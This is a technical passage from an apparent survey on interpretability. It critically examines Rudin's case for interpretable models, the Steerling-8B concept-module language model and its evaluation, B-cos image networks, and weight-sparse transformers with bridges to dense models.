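Results from open models suggest that other models share some of Haiku's mechanisms. *ADAG* (2026) reports that other researchers found very similar two-step circuitry for state capitals in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Those researchers interpreted the graphs by hand, which *ADAG* automates by sorting the features into 64 groups and using a language model to describe each group. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) studies how another model writes sentences of a specified length. It identifies a group of connected features that counts down to the end of the sentence and is also used in many other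 tasks. These features represent length and position with the same geometry as features in Haiku.

Such similarities can guide a search, but an open model is still a separately trained proxy for a closed one. The two-step route in Llama makes it more plausible that another model answers the Dallas question the same way. To find out, someone with access to that model has to replace Texas with California and check the answer.

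## Language models built to be interpretable

Researchers who explain a model after training have to check every explanation against the model. They can instead train a model that people can understand directly. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should do this whenever a model affects someone's health or liberty.

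### Rudin's argument and the replies

Rudin's central argument is that an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong on some inputs, and its users usually don't know which ones. If an explanation matched the model's output on every input, it would be an equivalent model, and nobody would need the original. The random forests fitted to DeBERTa's essay scores, for example, reproduced only part of the variation in those scores.

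*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that machine learning developed around low-stakes tasks such as handwriting recognition and online advertising, where an occasional error does little harm. It questions whether high-stakes decisions ever require an opaque model, and criticizes most developers for not even trying to build an interpretable one. In Yin's results on student scores, ridge regression did almost as well as TabPFN, which supports this criticism.

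One reply is that Rudin's evidence comes mostly from tables, whose columns already mean something to people. A model that adds points for age and previous arrests is easy to read, but a developer can't assign a fixed number of points to a token such as "not", because its effect depends on context. In the study of helpline chats, the best conventional model performed worse than BERTje and was hardly readable either, because it used many computed features.

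Another reply is that the fidelity argument applies only to explanations meant to replace the model. A lender can state exactly what income would have led its neural network to approve a loan, without reproducing the rest of the network. Approximate explanations are also useful when someone checks the result, as with the shortened GPT-4o prompts. Rudin's objection is strongest when nobody can check, as when a rejected applicant receives a list of reasons but has no access to the model.

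No scorecard can write text or answer open questions, so the simplest form of Rudin's proposal doesn't work for language models. Developers can still try to make part of one readable.

### Two conditions for a faithful attribution

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. They designed it around two conditions that an attribution must meet to be faithful:

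- **Agreement.** The scores predict how much the output changes when someone intervenes on the model, to within a stated tolerance.
- **Validity.** Developers have trained the model on the kind of altered input or internal state that the intervention creates.

Suppose an attribution gives "dull" a score of −2.0 in a film review. If removing the word raises the output by only 0.5, the attribution fails the agreement condition. If the output rises by 2.0 but the model has never processed a text with a gap in it, the attribution fails the validity condition, because the gap itself may have caused the change. LIME and SHAP often fail the validity condition on text.

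For a model to be interpretable by design, Madsen and colleagues also require its scored variables to take part in the computation, have accurate names, and together account for a stated share of the prediction. They don't claim that the rest of the model is readable.

### How Steerling-8B works

Steerling-8B learns to fill gaps in text, whereas most language models learn to predict the next token. Training replaces a random share of the tokens, from a few to nearly all, with a mask token, and the model predicts the originals. It writes text in blocks of 64 tokens. Each block starts fully masked, and the model repeatedly fills in the position where its prediction is most confident.

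Through this training, the mask token comes to mean that nothing is known about a position. An analyst can therefore use it as the reference value for an absent word. SHAPformer is similarly trained to handle missing groups of inputs.

The other change is a concept module between the last transformer layer and the final layer, which scores every possible next token. The module splits the transformer's output vector $h$ into three parts:

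$$h=\hat k+\hat u+\varepsilon$$

Here $\hat k$ is a weighted sum of vectors for 33,732 named concepts, and $\hat u$ is the same for 101,196 concepts that the model learns without labels. The remainder $\varepsilon$ is whatever the concepts don't capture. The final layer is linear, so the score of any token $y$ splits in the same way:

$$\ell_y=\hat k\cdot W_y+\hat u\cdot W_y+\varepsilon\cdot W_y$$

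where $W_y$ holds the final layer's weights for that token. For example, the word "goal" might have a score of 6.0, with 3.5 from a concept for football reports, 0.5 from other named concepts, 1.4 from unlabelled ones and 0.6 from the remainder. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unlabelled concepts contribute to a prediction, so a person could inspect all of them.

If an analyst sets the football concept to zero and holds everything else fixed, including the remainder, the score falls by exactly 3.5. Concept attribution therefore meets the agreement condition for this kind of edit. However, the sum is exact only because the remainder is defined as whatever is left over, like the error terms in Haiku's attribution graphs. The sum also covers only what happens after the transformer's 32 layers, so it can't show how those layers determined that the text was about football.

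### Teaching the model 33,732 concepts

No existing list of concepts was large enough to label a language model's training data, so Madsen and colleagues built one:

1. Mistral Small 3.1, an open language model, tagged 44 million short passages with words and phrases. This produced about 14 million different tags.
2. Software grouped the tags into 80,000 clusters by similarity of meaning and discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones.
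3. The Mistral model named the remaining clusters, and further rounds of merging removed near-duplicates. This left about 33,600 concepts, to which the researchers added labels for tone, references to demographic groups and topics relevant to AI alignment.
4. A smaller model, trained on these labels, then labelled the passages in the training data.

Steerling-8B was trained on 1.2 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, mathematics and code, then on another 150 billion with a larger share of mathematics and code. Training rewarded the model for predicting masked tokens and for activating the concepts each passage was labelled with, and penalised overlap between the named and the unlabelled concepts.

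A concept can still encode information that its name doesn't cover, which researchers call concept leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. Its contribution to the score would be numerically correct, but a reader would misunderstand it. To reduce leakage, the training software at first used the labelled concepts in place of the model's own predictions, then gradually switched to the predictions.

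### Testing the concepts

Madsen and colleagues report these results for the base model, which continues text, and for the version they then trained to follow instructions:

| Measure | Base model | Instruction-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of token scores from concepts (higher is better) | 87.6% | 89.3% |
| Match between a concept's name and the tokens it promotes, from 1 to 5 | 3.77 | 3.81 |
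| Overlap between named and unlabelled concepts (lower is better) | 1.55 | 2.86 |

The first measure counts unlabelled concepts as well as named ones, so it doesn't show how much of a prediction a reader can understand from the names. It also adds up absolute values. If named concepts contribute +10, unlabelled ones −9 and the remainder +1, the token's score is 2, and half of it comes from the remainder. The measure would still put the concepts' share at 95% (19/20).

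The second measure relies on ratings by the same Mistral model that tagged the passages and named the clusters, so it isn't an independent check. On its scale, 3 means the tokens partly represent the concept and 4 means they mostly do. Results on the third measure became much worse during instruction training.

In one test, nine annotators read lists of words typical of 100 concepts, and in 55% of their responses they judged that the words formed a recognisable concept. Eight annotators then rated how well different names fitted the word lists for 34 of the concepts. The automatically generated names scored 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.50 for names written by other annotators and 2.72 or less for names of similar but wrong concepts. The generated names therefore suit the words, but the words came from the labelled passages, not from Steerling-8B's activations, so this study supports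 the list of concepts more than the model.

### Steering as a test of validity

If a vector represents the concept "football", adding it inside the network should make the model write about football. Madsen and colleagues tried this with 72 concepts after the first stage of training. Roughly a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers added the vectors. The researchers attribute this to a failure of their own validity condition, because the model had never processed such additions during training.

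They then inserted four short training phases in which software added concept vectors and rewarded the model for responding to them. In a controlled comparison, these phases raised the combined steering score from 1.088 to 1.189, while benchmark results stayed about the same. The Mistral model again rated how strongly the concept appeared and how fluent the text was, each from 0 to 2. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two average ratings, so it is low if either average is low.

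| Method and stage of training | Concept | Fluency | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the concept in the prompt, after the first stage | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Adding the vector, after the first stage | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Adding the vector, after the second stage | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Adding the vector makes the concept more prominent than a prompt does, but reduces fluency. Even after the second stage, the combined score was no better than the earlier score with an ordinary prompt. This kind of steering also changes the vectors in several transformer layers, so the exact sum in the concept module doesn't predict the effect of steering.

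### Attribution to words and training passages

Steerling-8B's word scores come from integrated gradients, with the mask token as the reference point. Madsen and colleagues write that the path from the mask to the actual word passes through states on which they trained the model, but this is true only of the two ends. Halfway along, the input is the average of the vectors for the mask and for "dull", and the model never sees such an average in training. An analyst could avoid this problem by masking the word and running the model again. Masked training therefore makes a valid test of the word scores possible, but none of the four main interpretability measures tests them, so the result is still missing.

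Steerling-8B can also retrieve training passages that resemble its output. Madsen and colleagues say this does not identify the passages that caused the output. They argue that the similarity is meaningful if the same network compares the passages and makes the predictions. In their system, though, a different model produced the stored vectors, and a small additional network converts Steerling-8B's vectors to match them.

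Apart from the human ratings, a language model or a formula produced all these results, and Guide Labs ran every test itself.

### What interpretability costs in performance

Madsen and colleagues compare Steerling-8B with open models of similar size. They average scores over seven benchmarks for the base models and six for the instruction-trained models, and the two sets of benchmarks partly overlap.

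| Model | Base models | Instruction-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not included |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

They call both results competitive, given that the other models used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. The base model scores about 11% below its competitors' average, but the instruction-trained model scores 26% below. It solves 49.2% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, compared with 78.6% for LLaDA, which also learns by filling in masked tokens.

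The competitors are small models from 2023 to early 2025, so the gap to the leading models of 2026 is much larger. On GPQA, a set of difficult four-option science questions, Steerling-8B answers 29.5% correctly. Guessing would give 25%, and the leading models answer most of the questions correctly.

This comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from interpretability, because Steerling-8B also had less training, little mathematics and code at first, and an overly heavy masking schedule that lowered its results on general knowledge. A fair test would need a model of the same size trained on the same data without a concept module, which the comparison doesn't include.

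Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the module, and conclude that it worsens performance by the same small amount at every scale. The training budgets they list span a factor of 31 for models with the module ($10^{19}$ to $3.09\times10^{20}$ operations) and only 17 for ordinary models, rather than the three orders of magnitude they describe. Steerling-8B took $7.6\times10^{22}$ operations, about 250 times as many as the largest of these budgets, and its prediction error was slightly higher than expected from the small models (2.72 against 2.61). The conclusion may be right, but applying it to a leading model means extrapolating well beyond these experiments.

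In another experiment, the researchers removed the remainder $\varepsilon$ from a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, so that every prediction had to come entirely from concepts. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% with the remainder. They therefore kept the remainder in Steerling-8B, even though it leaves part of every prediction unexplained.

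### Exact sums in image networks

B-cos networks build a similar sum into models for images. An ordinary neuron multiplies the lengths of its weight vector $w$ and its input $x$ by the cosine of the angle $\theta$ between them. As *COMIX* (2025) explains, a B-cos unit raises the cosine to a power $B$ and keeps its sign:

$$\|w\|\,\|x\|\,|\cos\theta|^{B}\,\text{sign}(\cos\theta)$$

With $B=2$, a cosine of 0.9 becomes 0.81, but a cosine of 0.3 becomes 0.09. A unit therefore responds strongly only to inputs that closely match its weights, which pushes training to align the weights with the patterns that matter. For any one image, the layers are equivalent to a single matrix. Each pixel contributes its value times a weight, and these contributions sum to the output.

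*B-cos Networks* (2022) tested simple versions on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. The weights aligned much more closely with the images at $B=2.5$ than at $B=1$, which makes the weights easier to interpret as a picture. But results on such small images give little idea of how the design would compare with the leading vision models of 2026.

Here too, contributions that sum exactly to the output may not match the effect of removing an input. For example, a unit with $B=2$, weights $(1,0)$ and input $(3,4)$ outputs $5 \times 0.6^2 = 1.8$, because the input's length is 5 and its cosine with the weights is 0.6. The equivalent linear weights are $(0.6,0)$, so the first input contributes all 1.8 and the second contributes nothing. But setting the second input to zero raises the output to 3, because the equivalent weights change with the input. To find out what would happen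 if part of an image were missing, an analyst still has to remove that part and run the network.

### Transformers with most weights set to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), researchers at OpenAI tried to make a transformer's connections readable, rather than its concepts. In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron depends on many others. The researchers forced most weights to zero during training, which left each neuron with only a few connections.

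To find the circuit for a task, the researchers remove as much of the network as they can while it still performs the task. One task is to close a Python string with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. Early in the circuit, neurons detect a quotation mark and its type. At the end of the string, an attention head attends to the opening mark and copies its type, which determines the prediction. Someone can follow the circuit from input to output, including the attention step, which Haiku's attribution graphs don't explain.

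Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model with a comparable error in predicting text. The researchers could make a circuit as accurate as they liked by keeping more connections, so the sizes depend on the accuracy required.

The researchers also tested both whether each circuit could perform its task alone and whether the full model depended on it. Even if a circuit can perform the task alone, the full model might perform it using other parts. The researchers therefore disabled only the circuit, and performance fell sharply, so the model depended on it. This is stronger evidence than Guide Labs' ratings of concept names, although it covers only simple tasks that the researchers chose.

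*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) analyzes single weights in OpenAI's sparse coding model, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, a dense model with 70 million parameters. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be interpreted individually, far more than in the dense ones. The paper also counts weights of zero as interpretable, which makes the interpretable share of all weights look higher. Because one weight can play different roles in many circuits, a description based on one kind of text may not hold for another.

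For a transformer of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes its predictions worse. Larger models reduce this loss, but OpenAI's researchers found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights and keep the circuits readable. Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, is far behind the leading models of 2026, so sparse transformers are much further from replacing those models.

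### Bridges to an ordinary model

For this reason, the researchers also tried using a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with bridges, which are linear maps that convert a dense layer's vectors into the corresponding sparse layer's vectors and back. For example, a text might pass through three dense layers, cross a bridge and continue through the sparse layers. Training required good predictions along every such route.

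A researcher could then change a readable part of the sparse model, carry the change across a bridge and test whether the dense model responds as expected. However, the sparse model is now a proxy, so the proxy fidelity problem returns. Good predictions along mixed routes are evidence that the two models' vectors contain similar information where the bridges connect them, but the layers between those points can still compute differently.

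The difference in circuit size suggests that a sparse circuit is only a simplified description of the dense model it is bridged to. If that dense model also needs a circuit 16 times larger for the same task, the sparse circuit must omit some of its connections. The omitted connections might be redundant, or they might handle unusual inputs that the task didn't include. To find out, researchers would have to disable those connections in the dense model and test it on such inputs.
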